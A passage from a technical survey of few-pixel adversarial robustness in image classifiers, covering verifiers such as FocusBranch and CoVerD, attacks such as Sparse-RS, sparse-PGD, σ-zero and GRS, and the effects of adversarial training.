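| 20 | 15,504 | 157 million |
| 50 | 2.1 million | 1.2 million |
| 100 | 75 million | 32,000 |
| 200 | 2.5 billion | 960 |

Actual covering designs need more sets than this because the sets overlap. Large sets are also harder to prove safe, and each failure leads to more checks. The best set size depends on the network and the image.

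Calzone, which Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen published in 2023, chooses the sizes by sampling. As Deng and colleagues describe it, the program tests random pixel sets of each size, records how often the proof succeeds and how long it takes, and computes the sequence of splits with the lowest expected time. CoVerD, which followed in 2024, starts from designs whose sets can have different sizes. It considers several designs and predicts how much computation each would need before choosing one.

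Both programs originally checked each set with a box, in which all the set's pixels can change at once. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen replaced the box in CoVerD with the top-t rule, which allows only t of the set's pixels to change. CoVerD can therefore verify larger sets, so it needs fewer of them. On the largest budget that CoVerD's developers had tried for each network, the new version was 1.24 to 7.07 times faster, with a geometric mean of 3.16. These long runs used eight graphics cards, with a limit of five hours per image. The new version was sometimes slower, but only on images that both versions settled within minutes.

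### Ruling out a pixel in every combination

CoVerD must place all the changed pixels inside one set. Even if a pixel in the corner of the image has almost no effect, CoVerD still has to cover every combination that includes it. FocusBranch can rule out all of those combinations with a single bound.

Deng and colleagues call each piece of the ball a node. A node has a focus set S and a level l, and it contains the images in the ball with at most k − l changed pixels outside S. An attack that changes exactly k pixels must therefore change at least l pixels in S. At level 0, the node is the entire ball, whatever S is.

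The top-t rule needs only a small change to work on a node. To find the lowest value of a linear function, the verifier first takes the l most harmful pixels in S, then the k − l most harmful remaining pixels, whether or not they are in S.

Consider six pixels, a budget of three, and a linear lower bound on the margin that equals 2.2 at the original image. Each pixel can reduce the bound by at most:

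| Pixel | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest reduction | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Over the whole ball, the worst three pixels are A, B and C, which give a lower bound on the margin of 2.2 − 2.4 = −0.2, so the ball is undecided. In the node with focus set {D} and level 1, an attack that changes three pixels must include D, so it can lower the margin by at most 0.2 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.9. The margin stays at or above 0.3, and the node is safe. The nodes for {E} and {F} are also safe, with margins of at least 0.4.

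These three bounds rule out 19 of the 20 possible sets of three, because those sets include D, E or F, and leave only {A, B, C}. The verifier reaches it by adding one pixel at a time to the undecided focus sets, raising the level by one each time. It skips {A, D} because {D} is already safe.

In this example the bound for {A, B, C} would still be −0.2. In a real network, FocusBranch recomputes the straight lines that bound each neuron at every node, and these usually get tighter as the node gets smaller. The bound can therefore become positive even if the same pixels are still the worst. If it doesn't, a mixed-integer program settles the node.

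The verifier splits a node in one of two ways. If the focus set has exactly l pixels, where l is the node's level, it adds one pixel at a time. If the focus set is larger than l, FocusBranch uses a covering design. For example, with a budget of four, a node with focus set {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} and level 2 can split into three nodes with the four-pixel sets listed earlier. Each new node still allows two changed pixels outside its focus set. CoVerD with the top-t rule corresponds to always starting at level k, where no changed pixel can lie outside the focus set.

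### Choosing where to start

Starting at a low level can settle a huge number of pixel sets with a few bounds, but those bounds are looser. FocusBranch's planner samples nodes at every level and with many sizes of focus set. It estimates how often each kind of node is provably safe and how long the check takes, then chooses the starting level and splits with the lowest predicted time.

On most fully connected networks, the planner usually chooses a level below k. On convolutional networks it almost always chooses k, because the linear bounds there depend on so few pixels that allowing even one change outside the focus set makes them much looser. FocusBranch then searches much as CoVerD does with the top-t rule.

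On one fully connected network with 1,000 neurons, Deng and colleagues' program proved more digits safe when its planner could use both ways of splitting. Of the 70 digits to verify at 5 pixels, the full program proved 61 safe, compared with 56 when it could not add pixels one at a time and 49 when it could not use covering designs.

### How much FocusBranch proves

The main test used 13 networks of 384 to 34,688 neurons. Ten were trained on MNIST, two on Fashion-MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. Most were tested on 100 images with budgets of 3 to 6 pixels. The time limit was half an hour per case, or an hour for the largest network, on a server with four graphics cards.

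A case is one image on one network with one budget. Deng and colleagues left out images that the network mislabels and images with a known attack within the budget. Most of the known attacks on the grey images came from σ-zero, and others from earlier verifiers or from FocusBranch at smaller budgets. The remaining cases gave these results:

| Pixels that may change | Cases | Proved safe | Share |
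|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 86.6% |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 56.8% |
| Total | 3,189 | 2,799 | 87.8% |

These percentages are not robust accuracy, because their totals leave out images with a known attack. Testing 11 networks on 100 images each gives 1,100 network-image pairs. At 5 pixels, FocusBranch proved 641 pairs safe and left 99 undecided. Another 318 had a known attack, and the networks mislabelled the remaining 42 before any pixels were changed. The share that is correctly labelled and safe at 5 pixels is therefore between 58% and 67%.

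FocusBranch called a mixed-integer programming solver in only 206 of the 2,799 successful cases (7.4%) and settled the others with linear bounds alone.

On the same 740 five-pixel cases, CoVerD proved 100 and CoVerD with the top-t rule proved 375. The gap was widest on fully connected networks, where FocusBranch proved 367 cases, CoVerD with the top-t rule 179, and CoVerD only one. The time limit was half an hour, whereas the older programs ran for five hours in earlier tests, so these counts understate what they can eventually prove.

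Some of the improvement also comes from better use of the hardware, because FocusBranch checks many nodes in one batch and CoVerD with the top-t rule does not. Deng and colleagues repeated the comparison on one graphics card with no parallel work, mostly at 5 and 6 pixels. FocusBranch proved 432 cases, and CoVerD with the top-t rule proved 352. FocusBranch still led on fully connected networks, 292 to 197, but fell slightly behind on convolutional networks, 140 to 155. The new way of splitting the ball therefore helps mainly on fully connected networks, and batching accounts for most of the gain on convolutional networks.

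Results on colour images are much more limited. The test used a CIFAR-10 network with 4,852 neurons and ten images. The network labelled nine images correctly, and five of the ten had no known three-pixel attack. FocusBranch proved four of those five safe, averaging about five minutes each. Five cases are too few to estimate a success rate.

### The safe radii of one network

One of the networks, called afc1, shows how closely these results can determine global robustness. It is a fully connected MNIST network with 512 neurons, and its training was designed to make it provably robust to few-pixel changes. It labels all 100 test digits correctly. The images with no known attack give an upper limit on the number that are safe, and the proofs give a lower limit:

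| Pixels that may change | No known attack | Proved safe | Average time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | 90 | 0.3 seconds |
| 4 | 72 | 70 | 10 seconds |
| 5 | 57 | 52 | 18 seconds |
| 6 | 46 | 29 | 54 seconds |

At least 52 digits have a safe radius of 5 or more, and at most 46 have a safe radius of 6 or more. When the digits are ranked by safe radius, the 50th and 51st must therefore both have a radius of 5. This makes the median exactly 5, although the verifier left some digits undecided.

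The mean is harder to determine because the 46 digits with no known six-pixel attack could have any safe radius from 5 upwards, and the proofs stop at 6. We can still bound it by counting every radius above 6 as 6 and adding up the shares of digits that are safe at each budget from 1 to 6.

The test did not include budgets of 1 and 2 pixels. All 90 digits that are safe at 3 pixels are also safe at 1 and 2, and the other 10 may or may not be. This gives

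- lower bound: 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.90 + 0.70 + 0.52 + 0.29 = 4.21
- upper bound: 1.00 + 1.00 + 0.90 + 0.72 + 0.57 + 0.46 = 4.65.

The 10 fragile digits account for 0.20 of the 0.44 gap. Running the verifier on them at 1 and 2 pixels should remove that part with little computation. Another 0.17 comes from the 17 digits undecided at 6 pixels, and deciding those would need better proofs or better attacks.

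CoVerD with the top-t rule proved 90, 67, 30 and 13 of the same digits safe. With those figures, the lower bound on the capped mean would be 3.80, and the median could be anywhere from 4 to 5. The stronger verifier raised the lower bound by 0.41 on the same network.

The results also give exact radii for individual digits. Eighteen digits have a known four-pixel attack but no known three-pixel attack, and the verifier proved all of them safe at 3 pixels, so their safe radius is exactly 3. By the same reasoning, at least 13 digits have a safe radius of exactly 4 and at least 6 have exactly 5.

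The results are less certain for other networks. On a Fashion-MNIST network with 4,504 neurons, 47 of the 100 images had no known six-pixel attack, but FocusBranch proved only 4 of them safe. The true share of images that are safe at six pixels could be anywhere from 4% to 47%.

### What keeps the networks small

One obstacle is the number of pixels allowed to change. Raising it from 5 to 6 multiplies the number of pixel sets on an MNIST digit by about 130. It also loosens the bounds, because each bound must allow for another harmful pixel. The share of cases proved therefore falls from 87% to 57%.

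Bounds are also looser in larger and deeper networks, so checks on large pixel sets fail more often. The verifier must split those sets further and send more of the final pieces to the mixed-integer solver, whose programs also have more switches. On the network with 34,688 neurons, FocusBranch proved 8 of 9 cases at 3 pixels, but took 13 minutes on average and left the ninth undecided after an hour. Deng and colleagues did not try larger budgets on that network or on the CIFAR-10 network, because verification at 3 pixels already relied heavily on the solver for both.

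Larger images would be harder to verify even if the bounds didn't loosen. A 224 by 224 photograph has 1.26 billion pairs of pixels, about 4,100 times as many as an MNIST digit. If a verifier can't rule out most single pixels at level 1, it may have to compute a bound for a large share of those pairs, and each bound requires a pass through a much larger network.

Better bounds could help FocusBranch. It fixes the slope of each neuron's lower line, while other verifiers adjust these slopes to raise the final bound. Deng and colleagues suggest adjusting them within each node, although this would make every node slower to check. Changing the final solver looks less promising. When they replaced it with α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier for boxes, FocusBranch became ten times slower on average on their smallest network.

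Another way to save time is to verify similar images together. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen do this for L-infinity balls by joining the calculations partway through the network, where images of the same class have become more alike. If the joint proof fails, their program removes one suspect image and continues with the rest. This made complete verification 2.3 times faster on average and up to 4.1 times at best. Speedups of that size would help measure global robustness over a test set, but they are small compared with the 130-fold increase in pixel sets when one more pixel may change.

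## How do few-pixel attacks set upper bounds on the safe radius?

Any misclassified image that a few-pixel attack finds gives a valid upper bound on the safe radius, so the attack can overestimate the radius but never underestimate it. A poor search gives a loose bound, which makes the network look more robust than it is. When two attacks succeed on the same image, the one that changes fewer pixels gives the tighter bound.

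### Smallest change or fixed budget

Minimum-norm attacks search for a misclassified image with as few changed pixels as possible, so they give an upper bound on each image's safe radius. Fixed-budget attacks search for any misclassified image with at most k changed pixels, so they give an upper bound on robust accuracy at k.

Suppose a minimum-norm attack makes a classifier mislabel three digits by changing 7, 12 and 30 pixels. Their safe radii are then at most 6, 11 and 29, and robust accuracy at 10 pixels is at most 2/3. A fixed-budget attack with k = 10 might succeed on the first two digits, which would lower the accuracy bound to 1/3 and the second digit's radius bound from 11 to 9. For the first digit, it would give a bound of only 9, which is looser than 6, because such attacks usually change all k pixels.

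A single run of a minimum-norm attack gives a bound at every budget. A fixed-budget attack needs a new run for each budget, but it uses its whole search on the one the researcher wants to report.

### The first few-pixel attacks

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the saliency-map attack, or JSMA. The attack computes how fast each output of the network changes with each pixel, changes the pixels that most favour a chosen wrong label, and repeats. On MNIST, it reached the chosen label in 97.10% of attempts and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 of 784. Reaching a particular wrong label usually requires changing more pixels than reaching any wrong label, so these counts are loose upper bounds on the safe radius.

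Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack starts from a misclassified image that is close to the original in L2 distance. Zhong and Liu (2024) explain in *Sparse-PGD* that the attack ranks pixels by the size of the gradient multiplied by the change. It then restores the pixels that seem to matter least and searches again, changing only the rest.

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, changed only one pixel per image. Their attack needs only the network's confidences. It uses differential evolution, which starts with a population of candidate pixels, each with a position and a colour, mixes them to make new ones and keeps the better ones. Changing one pixel was enough to cause misclassification for 68.36% of the images in the Kaggle version of the CIFAR-10 test set and 16.04% of the ImageNet images, so those images have a safe radius of 0.

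The CIFAR-10 figure depends heavily on the setting. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) lists success rates of 64% to 72% for three networks on the Kaggle images, but 23% to 35% on the original test set, where the attack was more restricted.

SparseFool (2019) treats the boundary between two labels as flat near the image. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025) note in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* that it minimizes the L1 size of the change as an indirect way to keep the number of changed values low.

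Croce and Hein published two attacks in the same year. Like L0-TRE's upper-bound procedure, CornerSearch first tests each pixel separately and sorts the results. It tries the eight extreme colours at every pixel, which takes 8,192 evaluations on a CIFAR-10 image. It then draws random combinations of changes that favour the top of the list, instead of adding changes strictly in order. From a list of 100 changes, it draws the top change 199 times as often as the bottom one. Random draws let it find pixels that work well together even if none of them ranks first. Their other attack was PGD₀, the projection method described earlier. Zhong and Liu found that it often gets stuck.

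### σ-zero crosses the boundary again and again

The minimum-norm attack σ-zero replaces the count of changed values with the smooth approximation described earlier. It adds this to a penalty for failing to fool the network. The penalty is the margin plus 1 while the image keeps its label, and 0 once the label changes. Each step then goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the total and rescale it so that its largest entry is 1.
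2. Move the image against the gradient and keep every value between 0 and 1.
3. Reset every change smaller than a threshold, which starts at 0.3.
4. If the image is still misclassified, raise the threshold slightly. Otherwise lower it.
5. Store the image if it is misclassified and has fewer changed values than the best so far.

The attack therefore moves back and forth across the decision boundary. While the image is misclassified, the attack undoes pixel changes until the original label returns. It then changes pixels, often different ones, until the image is misclassified again.

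Cinà and colleagues compared it with other attacks on two MNIST networks, both trained to resist L2 and L-infinity changes. VFGA, one of the others, adds random noise to selected pixels. The boundary attack starts from a distant misclassified image and follows the boundary towards the original. These are the median numbers of changed pixels, with images that the network already gets wrong counted as 0:

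| Attack | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| SparseFool | 469 | 463 |
| PDPGD | 38 | 42 |
| VFGA | 27 | 57 |
| Boundary attack | 19 | 89 |
| σ-zero | 16 | 9 |

SparseFool alone gives an upper bound of 463 pixels on the second network's median distance to the nearest adversarial example, which is correct but almost useless. σ-zero lowers that bound to 9. The ranking of the two networks also depends on the attack. The second looks much more robust than the first under VFGA and the boundary attack, but less robust under σ-zero.

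Some of the high readings come from attacks that failed on many images. On one CIFAR-10 network, SparseFool succeeded on only 56% of the images, and its median was 3,072 changed values, which is every value in the image. A version of the boundary attack that must find its own starting point succeeded on 15%, so it had no finite median.

### Sparse-RS swaps pixels at random

Sparse-RS is a fixed-budget attack that uses no gradients. It starts by giving k random pixels random extreme colours. In every round it restores some of the changed pixels, changes the same number of others, and keeps the new image only if the loss, usually the margin, improves. Early rounds swap a large share of the pixels, and later ones swap only one or two.

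Suppose the attack can change up to two pixels, and it has changed A and B, leaving a margin of 0.6. It tries C in place of B, but the margin rises to 0.7, so it returns to A and B. It then tries D in place of A, and the margin falls to 0.3, so it keeps B and D. It stops when the margin falls below zero.

Sparse-RS, a simple method, beat the gradient-based attacks of its time. Croce and colleagues allowed 50 changed pixels, or 0.1% of the image, on ImageNet photographs. One ordinary network's robust accuracy was 13.0% against PGD₀ and 1.8% against Sparse-RS. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS made the network misclassify every image it had labelled correctly, using 25 or fewer network evaluations for half of them.

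Sparse-RS also showed that ABS, an MNIST classifier built as a defence, was less robust than it had seemed. ABS had looked unusually robust, with 69% robust accuracy at 12 pixels against the attack its designers used. Sparse-RS reduced that to 45%, and reduced a second version of the classifier from 77% to 49%. The test used only 100 digits, but the drop is far too large to be explained by the small sample.

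### Sparse-PGD moves a mask by gradient

Sparse-PGD is a fixed-budget attack that uses gradients to choose both the pixels and their values. It stores a proposed change for every pixel in the image, along with a score for every pixel. A mask switches on the k pixels with the highest scores, and only those changes appear in the altered image. In each step, the attack

1. computes the gradient of the loss at the altered image,
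2. moves the proposed changes by a fixed amount in the direction that the gradient's signs indicate,
3. raises or lowers each score according to the gradient multiplied by that pixel's proposed change,
4. switches on the k pixels that now have the highest scores.

For example, with k = 2 and scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for pixels A, B and C, the mask contains A and B. If a step changes the scores to 0.9, 0.75 and 0.8, C replaces B. Small steps often don't change the order of the scores, so the mask can stay the same. After three steps with the same mask and no success, the attack draws new random scores.

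Zhong and Liu use a projected version, which updates the proposed changes only at pixels in the mask, and an unprojected version, which updates them at all pixels. The unprojected version can therefore find a useful change for a pixel before that pixel enters the mask. Neither version is better on every network.

Sparse-AutoAttack combines the two versions of sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS, running each attack for up to 10,000 steps. It counts an image as broken if any of the three attacks breaks it, and later attacks run only on the images that earlier ones failed to break. At 20 pixels, one CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity changes kept 9.1% robust accuracy against the better version of sparse-PGD and 8.5% against Sparse-RS, but only 6.7% against the ensemble, because the attacks did not all break the same images.

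The need for several attacks is clearest on networks trained against one of them. Zhong and Liu tested a network trained on PGD₀'s adversarial examples, and it kept 56.0% robust accuracy against PGD₀ itself but 2.4% against the ensemble.

### Proposing a change and accepting it

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) describes every few-pixel attack as a search with two parts. The proposal specifies which pixels to change next and their new values, and the acceptance rule determines whether to keep the change. Sparse-RS proposes changes without the gradient and keeps only those that improve the attack, while Sparse-PGD uses the gradient to propose changes and keeps all of them, even those that make the attack worse.

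The paper uses a simplified example to show how much the acceptance rule matters. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and the attack may change up to 20 of them. Suppose 50 pixels are helpful, changing each one lowers the margin by the same amount, and the gradient gives no information about which pixels they are. The attack succeeds once it has changed 10 helpful pixels.

If the attack accepts every step, each set of 20 pixels is in effect a fresh guess. The chance that it contains at least 10 helpful pixels is at most

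C(20, 10) × (50/1024)¹⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸,

where C(20, 10) = 184,756 is the number of ways to choose 10 of the 20 pixels. The attack therefore succeeds at best once in about 7 × 10⁷ steps.

Now let the attack swap one random pixel at a time and keep only improvements. If it already has j helpful pixels, a swap improves the margin when it removes one of the 20 − j unhelpful pixels and adds one of the 50 − j helpful ones outside the set. The chance of this is

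(20 − j)/20 × (50 − j)/1004.

The chance that a step brings an improvement is about 1 in 20 at the start and still about 1 in 45 with nine helpful pixels in place. The ten improvements therefore take about 300 steps on average. The second search finds the helpful pixels one by one and keeps each, whereas the first has to find all ten together.

Croce and colleagues had earlier derived the same kind of sum for Sparse-RS on a linear classifier. In real networks, pixels differ in their effects, and a search can reach a set that no single swap improves even though a better set exists. The gap in the example also applies only when the gradient is useless. The example shows why a search that ignores the gradient can beat one that follows a bad gradient, but it doesn't show how often gradients are bad.

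### How a gradient misleads about a full jump

The gradient predicts small changes better than full jumps. For example, suppose a greyscale image has two black pixels, A and B. Brightening A by v changes the margin by −0.4v + v², while brightening B by v changes it by −0.1v.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the original value | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Predicted change for a jump to white | −0.4 | −0.1 |
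| Actual change for a jump to white | +0.6 | −0.1 |
| Actual change for a step of 8/255 | −0.012 | −0.003 |

The gradient correctly favours A for the small step that an L-infinity attack takes, but it also favours A for a full jump, which makes the network more confident in the original label. Even the best grey for A lowers the margin by only 0.04, so B is the better choice for an L0 attack, which counts either change as one pixel. An attack that accepts every step would change A and increase the margin, while one that checks the actual margin would reject that change and try another.

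In the measurements described earlier, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* found the gradient a weak guide on most CIFAR-10 networks. It was misleading on the two that Zhong and Liu had trained on sparse-PGD's adversarial examples, where the rank correlations between predicted and actual gains were −0.24 and −0.17. The pixels that looked most promising on those networks therefore tended to be worse than average. Researchers use the term gradient masking for cases where a network's gradients hide attacks that exist.

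Predictions about removing a changed pixel can be much more accurate than predictions about adding one. On the four ImageNet networks trained for robustness, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.63 to 0.65 for removals and 0.06 to 0.12 for additions.

### Gradient-guided Random Search

The same paper builds a fixed-budget attack from these measurements. Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS) swaps pixels as Sparse-RS does, but uses the gradient to make its proposals:

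1. Start with k random pixels at random values, and compute the margin and the gradient.
2. Predict how much each unchanged pixel would lower the margin, and how much each changed pixel contributes now.
3. Draw pixels to add, with a mild preference for large predicted gains. Draw the same number to remove, with a strong preference for small contributions.
4. Set each new pixel to the extreme colour that the signs of the gradient indicate.
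5. Compute the actual margin and keep the swap only if the margin has fallen.
6. Don't propose the same pixel again until the attack has accepted a swap, unless it runs out of pixels to propose.

The temperature, T, sets the strength of each preference. The attack standardizes the predictions to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then draws each pixel with probability proportional to e^(z/T), where z is its standardized prediction. For additions, T is 4, so a pixel four standard deviations above the mean is only 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as one at the mean. For removals, T is 1, so such a pixel is 55 times as likely.

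The mild preference protects the search from bad predictions. On three of the ImageNet networks, a few pixels have such extreme gradients that even T = 2 would in effect limit the additions to about two pixels out of 50,126. On two ImageNet networks, lowering T from 4 to 1 for additions raised the share of images left unbroken from 7.4% to 13.0% and from 7.8% to 11.0%.

### The attacks side by side

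The main test has 18 settings. Thirteen use CIFAR-10: an ordinary network is attacked at 5 and at 10 pixels, and 11 robustly trained networks are attacked at 20. The other five use ImageNet networks attacked at 50 pixels. Each setting covers 1,000 or 2,000 images that were not used to tune GRS. Every attack except PGD₀ runs for up to 10,000 steps without a scheduled restart; PGD₀ restarts every 100 steps.

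The table gives robust accuracy in percent for seven of the 18 settings, so the lowest figure in a row is the tightest bound. The sparse-PGD column shows the better of its two versions:

| Network and budget | PGD₀ | σ-zero | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, 5 pixels | 23.5 | 26.7 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L-infinity, 20 pixels | 23.7 | 23.3 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
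| CIFAR-10, trained against L2, 20 pixels | 15.1 | 26.9 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse-PGD (sAT), 20 pixels | 75.7 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 34.8 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse-PGD (sTRADES), 20 pixels | 85.1 | 85.8 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
| ImageNet, ordinary, 50 pixels | 48.2 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet, robustly trained XCiT, 50 pixels | 55.1 | 37.2 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

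The gap between the attacks is widest on the two networks trained against sparse-PGD. The two versions of sparse-PGD leave 75% to 84% of the images unbroken, while Sparse-RS leaves 35% to 61%. A researcher who tested the sAT network only with the attack used to train it would report more than twice the robust accuracy measured with Sparse-RS. On the XCiT network, sparse-PGD is the stronger attack, leaving 30.5% of the images unbroken while Sparse-RS leaves 40.3%, because the gradient is more useful there and a photograph has far too many pixels to search at random.

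GRS matched or beat the best single member of the ensemble in 17 of the 18 settings. It was significantly stronger than the whole ensemble in eight settings, level with it in nine, and weaker in one (the L2-trained network in the table). Checking the actual margin mattered most. When GRS accepted every swap without this check, the share of images it failed to break rose by 9 to 29 percentage points.

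GRS's success on the sTRADES network is partly unexplained. It left 3.4 points fewer images unbroken than Sparse-RS, even though no measurement of single swaps gives evidence that the gradient is useful on that network.

GRS also needs less computation. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, 10,000 steps use the equivalent of 30,000 forward passes per image, compared with up to 70,000 for the ensemble. In timing tests on CIFAR-10, GRS was 3.7 to 5.0 times faster, assuming that all three members of the ensemble run on every image. In normal use, the ensemble skips images it has already attacked successfully, so the difference should be smaller on fragile networks.

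σ-zero's poor results on CIFAR-10 need some care too. It minimizes the number of changed colour values, but this test counts pixels. Changing all three channels of one pixel costs σ-zero three times as much as changing one, so it has little reason to concentrate its changes in a few pixels. When Cinà and colleagues counted values instead and gave it 1,000 steps, σ-zero came first or joint first in 22 of 26 comparisons with fixed-budget attacks, including Sparse-RS and both versions of sparse-PGD.

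### How loose the best bounds still are

Even the strongest attacks miss many images that another attack can break. Across the CIFAR-10 settings, GRS broke 455 images that the ensemble missed, and the ensemble broke 263 that GRS missed. Combining them lowers robust accuracy on the XCiT network to 23.4%, compared with 28.4% for the ensemble alone.

More computation lowers the figures. On the sTRADES network, an earlier version of GRS left 58.0% of the images unbroken after 10,000 steps and 55.3% after 23,000. The longer run used about as much computation as the full ensemble, which left 61.3%. If an upper bound still falls when the search runs longer, it is probably some way above the true value.

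Only a proof can show how far an attack's upper bound lies above the true safe radius. On small networks, FocusBranch proved that almost every case with no known three-pixel attack was safe from such attacks, so the known attacks could have missed very few vulnerable cases. FocusBranch offers no comparable check on the much larger networks in the table.

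## Does training against L2 or L-infinity changes protect against few-pixel changes?

On CIFAR-10, networks trained against L2 or L-infinity changes resist few-pixel attacks better than ordinary networks, but most of the benefit is gone once an attacker can change 20 pixels. Training directly against few-pixel changes protects better, although the published figures exaggerate the advantage.

Adversarial training means training a network on attacked images. For each batch of training images, an attack searches a chosen ball around each image for the change that most increases the network's loss. Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. On CIFAR-10, the ball usually has a radius of 8/255 for L-infinity or 0.5 for L2. The network never trains on images outside the ball, so testing is the only way to find out whether it also resists few-pixel changes.

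### How much protection carries over

Zhong and Liu ran such a test on CIFAR-10 with sparse-AutoAttack, the ensemble of three few-pixel attacks. The table gives accuracy in percent, with ranges where several networks had the same kind of training:

| Trained against | Networks | Unaltered images | 10 pixels changed | 20 pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 93.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity, radius 8/255 | 4 | 84.6–92.4 | 22.6–25.0 | 5.3–6.7 |
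| L2, radius 0.5 | 4 | 89.8–95.2 | 30.6–43.8 | 4.9–14.1 |
| L1, radius 12 | 2 | 76.2–80.7 | 43.2–45.9 | 16.8–16.9 |
| L0, using PGD₀ | 2 | 77.5–90.6 | 13.9–15.1 | 2.4–4.5 |
| L0, using sparse-PGD (sAT) | 1 | 84.5–86.4 | 57.4 | 36.2 |
| L0, using sparse-PGD (sTRADES) | 1 | 89.8 | 71.6 | 61.7 |

For the L0 rows, Zhong and Liu trained separate networks for the two budgets.

L1 training protects best among the methods that don't use L0, perhaps because the L1 ball contains more of the few-pixel changes. Four colour pixels have 12 values, and each value can change by at most 1, so the L1 ball of radius 12 contains every four-pixel change. The L2 and L-infinity balls don't even contain every one-pixel change. Croce and colleagues also found that an L1-trained network was less vulnerable than an L2-trained one, especially when they counted changed colour values instead of pixels.

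Training a network on few-pixel changes isn't enough to protect it against them if the training attack is weak. The networks trained on PGD₀'s few-pixel changes did worse at both budgets than every network trained against L-infinity, L2 or L1 changes.

The newest results come from *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, which tested four 18-layer networks at several budgets. Here an image counts as broken if either sparse-AutoAttack or a version of GRS breaks it:

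| Pixels that may change | Ordinary | Trained against L-infinity | Trained against L2 | sAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 42.3 | 57.8 | 70.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 20.8 | 29.1 | 56.4 |
| 15 | at most 0.1 | 8.3 | 11.5 | 43.6 |
| 20 | at most 0.1 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 31.9 |
| 30 | at most 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 16.7 |

L2 training gives about an eighth of the protection of sAT at 20 pixels, although a test at only 5 pixels would suggest that it gives most of that protection.

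Less protection carries over on ImageNet. With 20 changed pixels, an ordinary ResNet-50 (a common 50-layer network) kept 17.6% robust accuracy against sparse-AutoAttack, and two ResNet-50s trained against L-infinity changes kept 19.1% and 16.9%. The test used 1,000 images, so differences this small could be chance. At 50 pixels, both L-infinity-trained networks kept 7.6%, compared with 2.6% for the ordinary one. Images that a network mislabels before any pixels are changed count as failures, so these figures can understate the protection if training lowers ordinary accuracy. XCiT, a different network design, kept 46.1% at 20 pixels after L-infinity training, but without an ordinary XCiT for comparison, we can't tell how much of that comes from the training.

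At 10 pixels on CIFAR-10, all four L2-trained networks did better than all four L-infinity-trained ones. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) describes a possible cause. In its CIFAR-10 experiments, L-infinity training concentrated the network's gradient on fewer input values, while L2 training did not. As with the two linear classifiers earlier, relying on fewer pixels should help a few-pixel attacker. But L-infinity training also reduced the gradient's total size, which should make each changed pixel less harmful, so the net effect could be either more or less few-pixel robustness.

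### Counting the pixels that an attack happens to change

Duhme and colleagues studied the same question by holding the damage constant and counting the changed pixels. They measured a change δ by its Lp size, the p-th root of the sum of |δᵢ|ᵖ over all values i, so p = 1 gives L1 and p = 2 gives L2. They trained nine convolutional and transformer networks on four image datasets. Adversarial images made up three quarters of each batch, with p drawn at random between 1 and 2.

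Duhme and colleagues then attacked these adversarially trained networks and ordinary ones, adjusting the size of each attack until accuracy fell to a third of its normal value. When p was close to 1, the attacks generally changed a larger share of the pixels on the adversarially trained networks than on the ordinary ones. On the adversarially trained transformers, the attacks changed almost the whole image. They conclude that adversarial training is particularly effective against sparse attacks.

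The pixel counts are weak evidence for this. The attacks limit the total size of the change and don't try to minimize the number of changed pixels. A more robust network also needs a larger attack to bring its accuracy down to a third, and a larger attack has to spread over more pixels because pixel values can't leave their range. If every pixel of a grey image is at 0.5, a change of L1 size 10 must involve at least 20 pixels, and one of size 40 at least 80. The count could rise fourfold even if both networks could be fooled by changing just three pixels.

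The attack algorithm also affects how many pixels change. Duhme and colleagues used one attack for p = 1 and another for p = 1.01. The two limits are almost identical, yet the attacks changed noticeably different numbers of pixels on the same networks.

These pixel counts are only very loose upper bounds on the safe radius, so they can rise even if the radius doesn't. Robust accuracy is the better measure because it comes from attacks that search for few-pixel changes. On CIFAR-10 both measures rise, but the ResNet-50 results at 20 pixels show that the benefit can be close to zero.

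### Why training against few-pixel changes is difficult

Adversarial training attacks every image on each pass through the data, so the attack has to be fast. Sparse-RS is strong after thousands of network evaluations, but Zhong and Liu found it useless for training when limited to 20. Sparse-PGD works with 20 steps, but training with it is slow. On one graphics card, Zhong and colleagues needed more than five hours to train a CIFAR-10 network this way and 325 hours for ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.

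Cutting the training attack to one step produces a network that resists only that attack, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. The one-step attack described earlier failed this way because it chose the wrong pixels. Zhong and colleagues found that adding random noise at the start of the attack helps with other distances but not with L0. Accuracy on unaltered images also swung widely throughout training.

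They trace part of the problem to the shape of the loss. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be two settings of the network's weights, and let δ₁ and δ₂ be the worst changes to an image under each. The gradients that training follows at the two settings can differ by up to

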